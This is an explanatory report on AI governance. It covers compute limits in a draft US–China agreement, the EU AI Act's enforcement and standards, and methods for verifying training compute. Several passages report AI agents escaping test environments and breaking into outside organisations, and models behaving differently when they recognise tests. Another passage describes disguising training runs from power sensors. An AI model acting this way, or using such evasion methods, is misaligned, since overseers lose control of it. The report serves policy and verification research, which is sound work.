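A division of the technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled activities under monitoring. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

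Whether these restrictions are necessary depends partly on how researchers make discoveries. If they have to test an idea at great scale to know whether it works, a compute limit already slows research. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that, in a review of past advances, the largest ones needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that most measured gains came from a few changes that mainly help large models. An earlier estimate put a decade of progress at a factor of 22,000, but the gain could be as small as a factor of 20 for a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP. This reduces the concern about people with very little hardware, but the MIRI draft would still allow supervised training at up to 10²⁴ FLOP, where these changes help considerably. The transformer itself came from experiments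 that used less than a hundredth of the 10²² FLOP that the draft leaves unmonitored.

Epoch AI's article from February suggests that better data, rather than better algorithms, accounts for most of the recent gains, though the evidence is weak. If so, a ban that covered only algorithms would miss the main source of progress. The MIRI draft avoids this problem because the methods it can restrict include the selection and generation of training data.

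### Objections to the research restrictions

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. The exemption for specific applications would reduce these losses, but only for systems built for a single purpose. A general-purpose model that could help with medicine, engineering and law would still be illegal if it needed too much compute. More efficient chips would also save electricity in data centers doing harmless work.

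The restrictions would also limit scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear law, under which some information is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons research was in the 1940s, because universities and companies around the world already do it openly.

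The Asilomar conference of 1975 is a gentler precedent. Biologists there agreed to voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, which ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. The MIRI draft would prohibit a whole direction of research, which researchers are less likely to accept voluntarily.

The boundaries are also vague. The draft forbids methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed, without defining either term. A technique that lets a hospital train a diagnostic model on fewer patient records might work equally well for a general-purpose model. Alignment research has the same problem, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful. Researchers could ask for a ruling, but the boundary could move later, and the draft calls for penalties strong enough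 to deter violations. Cautious researchers would probably avoid legal work close to the boundary.

Rules could instead make research public rather than ban it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends a US–Chinese agreement that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms after a temporary pause in training. Governments could then see a sudden advance coming and adjust the limits. But everyone else would see it too, including groups outside the agreement, so publication could make any compute limit ineffective sooner.

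### Computing power after the initial training

The shift toward post-training makes the size of the initial training run a poorer guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The MIRI draft accounts for this shift fairly well because its definition of training includes any process that changes a model's weights.

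The law does not limit the computing power used for inference, which is when a finished model answers a question or carries out a task. A model can often do better by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Ansari gives a hypothetical case in which a capability that would normally need 10²⁶ FLOP of training needs only 10²⁴ with enough additional inference. Such a model would be 100 times smaller by the law's measure.

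Inference is also becoming cheaper and more plentiful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that, for open-weight models, better software cuts the price of reaching a given test score to about a third each year, on top of savings from cheaper hardware. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *Publications* page that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

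These trends weaken an assumption behind the MIRI draft. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that governments could let people keep running existing models because those models did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to building superintelligence. METR's recent estimate that AI had nearly doubled the speed of AI research inside Anthropic suggests that this has changed. If the estimate is roughly right, models still running after a halt to training could help their owners get around the halt. Scher and colleagues had warned that a late agreement would also need controls on inference, which would be more invasive.

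Adding an inference limit might require companies to examine what individual customers ask, which raises privacy problems that counting chips does not. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as the two become more alike. Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful for identifying models that need closer attention, but that they are not enough on their own.

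### Limits based on capabilities

A limit on what models can do would not weaken as algorithms improve, because it would apply however a developer reached the capability. It would also leave harmless large models unrestricted. But it is hard to define such a limit so that people can test for it in time to prevent harm.

The treaty Miotti proposed in 2023 would ban AI with human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". It does not specify which tasks, how many, or which humans, so a government that wanted to continue development could always name a task at which its model still failed. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody can safely test. It therefore adds a presumption that any unauthorised training above its compute limit is intended to produce superintelligence, so in practice that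 limit determines what is banned.

More precise tests create other problems. Negotiators would have to choose them years in advance, without knowing what the next models will be good at. Developers could train models to score just below the limit, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Two rival governments would probably find it hard to agree on whether a model had reached a threshold, since there have already been arguments over whether Anthropic's models have reached the company's own.

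A capability limit also allows computing hardware to keep growing. In the scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled such a pause with illustrative numbers, assuming that computing power doubles every six months. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. Two years later, it would need less than six months because it would have far more chips, so the other side would have less time to notice and respond. The MIRI draft allows for limits on yearly chip production partly for this reason.

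The two kinds of limit work better together. A compute threshold can determine which projects need scrutiny before they start, and capability tests during and after training can determine whether they may continue. The MIRI draft partly combines them for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where the technical body could request copies of a model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

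### Questions to ask of a proposed limit

- Which existing models would it have prevented? A limit that would have stopped none of them rests on the judgment that today's models are safe enough.
- How long would the largest unmonitored group of chips take to reach it? The calculation should cover further training of existing models, and the fastest number format that the chips support.
- How much protection would remain after three years if the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, or by a factor of 20?
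- Could a developer reach the same capability through distillation or more inference without breaking the rule?
- Can a developer tell in advance whether a project is legal? This is easy with a compute limit, harder with a research restriction, and often impossible with a capability limit.
- Which beneficial projects would it stop, and who could exempt them?
- Who can tighten it, and how fast? Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can lower a compute limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it.

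## Writing technical standards and making them binding

A single sentence of law can require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, but someone must then specify which tests to run, how many attempts the model gets at each task, and what the developer must record. Legislators usually leave these details to technical standards. Private organisations write most standards, which are not binding until a law, customer or insurer requires compliance.

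### How committees write a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, produce many of the international standards for computing. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country. A joint subcommittee that includes American and Chinese experts has handled AI since 2017.

ISO describes the opening vote on its website. Training slides from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge (*Opplæringstrinn II*), give the usual length of each vote.

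| Stage | What happens | Length of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A simple majority of the committee's participating members must agree that the world needs the standard, and at least five must nominate experts | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | A group of experts writes the text | No national vote |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment and try to reach consensus. The committee can skip this stage | 8 weeks |
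| Draft standard | National bodies vote on a nearly finished text | 12 weeks, after 8 weeks for translation |
| Final draft | National bodies vote again if the committee adds this stage | 8 weeks |

A draft passes if two thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it, according to ISO's planning guide. If 30 participating countries vote, eight can therefore block it. This favors broad procedural requirements, which few countries oppose, over numerical pass marks.

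The default schedule for writing a standard allows 36 months, and an accelerated one allows 24. At the growth rate Epoch AI has measured, the capacity of the largest AI data center would increase about 35-fold in 36 months.

The two main European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, follow a similar sequence of drafting, public enquiry and voting. Countries can ignore an ISO standard, but once CEN or CENELEC approves a European standard, all of its national members must adopt it and withdraw any standard that conflicts with it.

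In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards by April 2025 to support the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The work fell far behind. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced exceptional measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought the shortcuts could undermine consensus.

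One of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management, followed in July 2026 and took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The delay in writing the standards also affected the law. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay that depended partly on when the standards would be ready, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Lawmakers then moved the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. When a government ties a legal duty to a standard that hasn't been written, the committee drafting the standard can influence when the duty begins.

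### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an AI standard published in December 2023. It covers a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines a company uses to run its AI work. The company must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess its risks and the effects of its systems on people. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and record-keeping, and the company must justify leaving any out.

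An outside auditor interviews staff and samples records to check that the system works as described, but does not normally test the model. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose one developer accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, and another accepts 1 in 10. Both can earn the certificate if they document the decision and follow their own procedures. A certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly checks, and a developer may release several models in that time.

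Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Its models' break-ins in 2026 do not show that the auditors made a mistake, because a company can manage risk systematically and still misconfigure a test environment. The certificate is better evidence that the company keeps records and has named people responsible for them, which helps later inspectors.

CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 partly because ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of people outside the organisation.

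### How a voluntary standard gains force

A law can make a standard compulsory by naming it, or offer it as one way to comply. The EU usually does the latter. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks that it reflects the law and then lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows a listed standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it doesn't. A company can choose another method but has to show that it is good enough. Following a listed standard saves so much work that *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations, calls such standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

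Governments can also use their buying power to get standards adopted. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use products validated against the FIPS 140 standard, so suppliers get their products validated even if they also sell to private customers. A government could similarly buy AI models only from developers that follow an agreed testing standard, though developers that don't want the contract could ignore it.

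Insurers have also pushed companies to meet technical standards. In the 1890s, American fire insurers funded the electrical testing that grew into Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark became hard for manufacturers to do without. An AI insurer could offer lower premiums to developers with good test results. But insurers need records of past losses to set prices, and none could pay for a global catastrophe. Developers also have little reason to insure against a catastrophe that would bankrupt them anyway.

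Trade rules also give international standards legal force. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must base their product regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. A regulation that follows an international standard for such an aim is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. In 2002, Peru won a case against a European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, because an international food standard allowed sellers to use the name for other species if they labelled them suitably.

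Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, an ISO standard on testing AI models could help a country defend strict rules against a trade complaint. But a weak standard could give foreign developers an argument against anything stricter. The agreement covers only goods, and access to a model over the internet is probably a service, for which WTO rules on standards are looser. WTO rulings have also been harder to enforce since the organisation's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019.

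### From company practice to European law

Developers were testing for dangerous capabilities, and describing the tests in their safety frameworks, before any law required it. The AI Act requires some of them to do such testing.

The Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model as one trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model should be exempt. The Commission can also designate smaller models and adjust the threshold.

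GPT-6 Astra is at about 94 times the threshold. As better algorithms reduce the compute needed, equally capable models will fall below the threshold, and the Commission will have to find and designate them itself.

| Source of the requirement | What it requires on testing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | Tests that the company chooses, against thresholds it sets | None, unless a law requires the company to follow it |
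| AI Act, Article 55 | State-of-the-art evaluation, including attempts to make the model misbehave, and steps to reduce systemic risks | Binding |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Tests for named risks, normally with independent evaluators, and a report to the EU's AI Office | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance |
| Harmonised European standard | None yet for these models | Would give a presumption of conformity |

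The last row is empty because the standards CEN and CENELEC are writing for the Act concern high-risk systems, as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) describes. For frontier models, the Code of Practice takes the place of such standards.

Independent experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Its safety chapter requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Evaluators must try to draw out the model's full abilities and reduce the chance that it hides them. Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

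A signatory to the code can go without independent evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code needs something like the second exception because qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer that wants to avoid outside scrutiny has little reason to search hard.

In August 2025, the Commission listed 26 signatories to the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in another way. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports more than 180 signatories to a separate code on labelling AI-generated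 content.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the office can fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

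The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The answers about access could show whether the code's rule on independent evaluators has changed what companies do.

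The office is now examining incidents that happened during testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and made formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). In November, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

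On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The cases may depend on the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers think it covers internal testing, while Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If those lawyers are right, the Act requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities but does little to regulate accidents during those tests. A regime that copies the European duty should state explicitly that the duty covers the containment of models under test.

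The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain, CeSIA and others warned in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about training compute and test results.

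### Joint tests by national institutes

Even skilled government testers can get different results from the same model. To study why, several governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found three published joint exercises, the latest from July 2025. It is one of the few papers that examine who designed each test and who ran the models.

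The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to make up answers, and its abilities in several languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, they used two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and documented their methods so that other members could see how differences affected the results.

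An example with illustrative numbers shows how large such differences can be. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 30%. A tester who allows ten and counts any success will report

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

Both results are correct, but only the second shows what a persistent attacker could do. A law that limits "success rate" without specifying the number of attempts would let developers choose the more convenient figure.

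The second exercise, in February 2025, tested safeguards in languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes how the testers translated thousands of prompts and had both people and AI models judge the answers. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and human and AI judges sometimes disagreed. A developer that tests only in English could therefore miss failures that affect people using other languages.

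The third exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led on cybersecurity. The United States did not take part. For fraud and leaks, the testers used two models as agents and two others as judges, across nine languages (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026)). People then marked the results and could see the AI judges' verdicts as they did so. Seeing the verdicts saves time, but it may lead people to agree with the AI more often than they would on their own. A standard that relies on AI judges should require some people to mark results without seeing the verdicts.

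The network designed these exercises to improve methods, so they did not assess whether any model was safe to release. In July 2026, it published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, which includes guidance on running an evaluation, tracking its results and finding errors in it. The signatories of the Paris declaration, who promised a common evaluation framework, could start from this document. ISO could also turn parts of it into a formal standard, but the United States did not take part in the last exercise, which is a problem for any method meant for American models.

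### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 countries have tried to use reporting to make developers easier to compare. In October 2023, under Japan's presidency, they agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Participants answer questions in seven areas, such as how they identify risks and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

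Twenty organisations took part in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies, as well as much smaller organisations. Meta and the leading Chinese developers did not take part.

Companies answer the same questions under the OECD's reporting framework, which makes it easier to notice when one has no answer on a topic where its rivals do. But the OECD does not verify the answers, and a company can describe a testing process at length without reporting how its model performed. The framework would be more useful to regulators if it asked for results in a fixed format, including the number of attempts and the tools the model could use.

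### Slow drafting, company influence and immature tests

Standards bodies can work faster if they require less consensus. The Code of Practice took about ten months, less than a third of ISO's default schedule, because a small group of experts controlled the text and national bodies did not vote on it. Regulators could also put requirements that change slowly, such as record-keeping and evaluators' access to models, in a formal standard and have an expert group update the list of tests every few months.

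Company influence is harder to remove, since companies employ many of the people who understand the subject. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that just over half of the members it could identify on the European AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on the committee. Without industry experts, the committee might write tests that nobody could run, so a better remedy would be to fund independent experts with public money, publish drafts and record who proposed each change.

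The public also needs access to finished standards. Standards bodies earn money by selling them, so citizens may have to pay to read documents with legal effects. In March 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in a case on toy safety that the public interest required the Commission to release the standards in question.

Weak tests are a more serious obstacle. Models that recognise a test may behave differently in real use, and a standard could keep a misleading test in place for years. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* treats some basic questions about evaluation as open. For now, standards can require developers to disclose how they tested a model and to keep the records, so that others can repeat the test. Standards can add pass marks once different testers get similar results.

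### Rival standards

China, the United States and the European Union mean partly different things by "safety". A Chinese national standard for generative AI services, in effect since November 2025, lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and their models should refuse at least 95% of the questions that call for refusal. The European code centers on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. A high score on the Chinese test would not necessarily show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

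In the United States, the best-known federal document is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. California's law on frontier AI has a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The EU would presume that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but California's law would not cover it.

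Governments have settled some earlier conflicts over standards through trade pressure. In 2003, China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI. China shelved the requirement in 2004 after American objections, and ISO's members rejected WAPI in favor of a rival standard in 2006. Manufacturers wanted devices that worked everywhere, which gave both sides a reason to settle. AI models do not have to work with one another in the same way, so rival safety standards could persist much longer.

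Governments may be able to agree on how to measure AI systems even if they disagree on what to allow. American and Chinese testers could adopt the same rules for counting training compute and run the same set of hacking tasks with the same number of attempts. Each government could then set its own pass mark and still interpret the other's results.

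## Checking that states and companies comply

If American and Chinese testers measured AI systems in the same way, they could compare results, but only if each side believed that the other had reported all its models and training runs. Verification means checking such reports. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks, because each could be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments.

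### Declared and undeclared computing power

A company or state that runs AI chips can break an agreement by misreporting what it does with them, or by omitting some of the work or chips from its reports. Baker and colleagues base their verification framework on this distinction and arrive at four claims that inspectors have to check.

| Kind of use | Claim to check | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
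| Declared | The report is accurate | A developer reports a small training run but carries out a larger one |
| Declared | The reported work follows the rules | A developer openly deploys a model without a required safety test |
| Undeclared | Known data centers do no other large-scale work | A site also trains a second model that its owner doesn't report |
| Undeclared | No large group of chips exists outside the declared sites | A state runs a secret data center |

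A cheater will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching each of three other kinds of violation but only a 20% chance of finding a secret data center, their chance of catching a determined cheater is about 20%, and better checks on declared sites would not raise it.

The framework covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Smaller projects are harder to distinguish from measurement errors, and looking for them would mean monitoring many more people's computers.

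### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather evidence, which they call layers. Each could help check all four claims if fully developed. Three use technology that still needs substantial research. The other three rely on people, and governments could start using them fairly quickly.

Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data and get a result without seeing each other's information. Together, these features could produce a signed certificate linking a model to the code and data used to train it. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic.

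This layer offers the clearest view of a chip's work, but today's chips have poor security. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in versions of such features made by Intel and its rival AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after selling a chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues also doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a state.

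Network taps are separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors compare the sample with what the declared work should produce. Engineers can design taps purely for security, and both sides can examine them before installation. However, the most revealing taps would have to be so close to the chips that manufacturers would need to redesign the surrounding hardware. Researchers also don't yet have a complete method for using this traffic to prove that a cluster did only the declared work.

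Analog sensors measure physical effects of computing, such as power use and heat. A chip can report its own power use, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) warns that these readings come from hardware the operator controls. An inspector's own meter avoids this problem. Because every operation uses energy, the meter helps inspectors estimate the most undeclared computing a site could have done. They would still need to model accurately how much power each kind of work requires.

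Whistleblower programs give employees a safe way to report violations. Inspectors could show staff some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet them regularly in person, which would make it harder for a state to silence them. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Governments could also offer rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

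Inspectors can interview employees who have not come forward and look for inconsistencies. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Interviews are less useful when people can lie well. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies can use human sources, intercepted messages and hacking to check compliance, even if the state being checked refuses to cooperate. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it knows something, so other countries may have to take its word. States with weak intelligence services would depend on states with stronger ones.

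Human sources such as whistleblowers also protect the technical checks, since tampering with chips or sensors usually takes several people, any of whom could report it. These sources may become less useful as AI takes over more of the work, because a project with ten employees has far fewer potential whistleblowers than one with a thousand.

### How much protection six layers provide

Suppose that each of the six layers has a 10% chance of detecting a violation, and that the layers succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

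1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%

If all six share a weakness, they may succeed or fail together, and the combined chance of detection could be little more than 10%. If five share a weakness and the sixth is independent, the chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. A penalty that deters cheating when the chance of detection is 47% would have to be almost five times as large if the chance were 10%.

It is therefore worth checking whether the layers of verification are independent before counting them. Whistleblower programs and interviews both depend on whether staff are willing to protect the project, while taps and sensors both depend on inspectors having access to the site. A government that controls the staff and the site could weaken all four at once.

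Improving one layer can also do more than adding several weak ones. If six independent layers each have a 10% chance of detection, raising one of them to 60% would bring the combined chance to 76%. It would take 14 layers at 10% each to do as well.

### Tests of power sensors

Researchers tested analog sensors in several experiments in 2026. In one, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 AI chip (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). They made 930 five-second recordings of the current while the chip ran 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

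The researchers then disguised training in four ways and tested the detection software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. The software caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. An additional rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a sensor that cheaters can sometimes evade may still slow them down.

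Inspectors cannot anticipate every way to disguise a workload. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore tests software trained to recognise only declared work, from the current a GPU draws, and to flag everything else. On one H200 GPU, the software detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

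At that rate, sensors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large hidden training run should set off many sensors at once, so inspectors could look for patterns across chips. But Kimpson's experiment used only one chip and a very small model. The chip was also idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours, so the false-alarm rate for busy chips is uncertain.

This method also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. An incomplete recording may cause constant alarms, which at least alert inspectors to the problem. If an operator corrupts the recording, the system may miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording, repeat it over several sessions and regularly test the system with work they know to be training.

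Metering the power of a whole data center would take far less equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computing power to get the same result. The power data came from a simulation, so the method still needs a trial at a real data center.

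### Following a declared training run

Suppose a developer plans to train a model for 90 days on 100,000 H100s. Before starting, it registers the site, chips, code, data and expected training compute. Inspectors check the chips against a registry, and sensors or taps monitor the site during training.

At regular intervals, the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights and other information needed to resume training. It gives inspectors a hash of each checkpoint, which is a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can work out the file from the hash alone. The developer can therefore keep its model secret, but it cannot later substitute a different checkpoint without inspectors noticing.

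Inspectors cannot simply repeat the whole training run and compare the results. As *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs that start from different random weights will produce different models. But a few steps from a known checkpoint, using the same data in the same order, should give almost identical results. Inspectors can therefore choose short segments at random and re-run those. If a share *f* of the segments is false and they check *k* of them, the chance of choosing at least one false segment is

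1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. For a run with 100,000 segments of equal length, those checks would take 0.3% of the original computation.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a similar check based on a record of every update to the model. Each update must begin where the previous one ended, and inspectors can replay the steps. The paper proves that an accurate record of a valid run will always pass, which protects honest developers from false accusations. Catching a dishonest developer is harder, because fabricated records might pass a partial re-run, as Baker and colleagues warn. They list better tests for such records as an open problem.

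Inspectors also have to re-run the developer's computations without exposing its secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small computing cluster that inspectors supply and secure, in a building where the developer controls what leaves. The developer brings in its checkpoints, data and code, and the cluster re-runs the work and compares the results with the declaration. It can also test whether the model itself follows the rules. Inspectors might receive only a pass or a fail.

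Finally, inspectors compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. At 40% of peak speed, the 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the developer declares 2.5 × 10²⁶, it has to explain the difference, perhaps by showing that some chips were idle or broken. At this scale, an uncertainty of 5% is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 16 times the amount at which the MIRI draft would ban a training run. This accounting can support a limit near today's frontier, but it cannot by itself enforce a much lower limit at a very large site.

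### Recording what enters and leaves a data center

The United States and China may not trust any computer chip enough to let it inspect their data centers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a recording device that doesn't need such a chip. The device would sit on every connection between a data center and the outside world and calculate hashes of the data passing through. Inspectors would keep the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

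Later, inspectors could select a hash and require the operator to produce the matching data. A secure facility would then repeat the declared work and check whether it gave the same output. By the sampling formula above, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreported one record in 1,000.

Each side supplies some of the device's processors and checks the other's. Optical splitters, simple parts that divide a beam of light, give the operator a copy of everything sent to inspectors, so it can confirm that only hashes leave. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before revealing it, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

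The device exists only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical connection at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues point out that other engineers have built similar traffic-cleaning equipment that works at that speed. They estimate that, even on pessimistic assumptions, storing a year of output from a 100,000-chip site would require about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of the data center.

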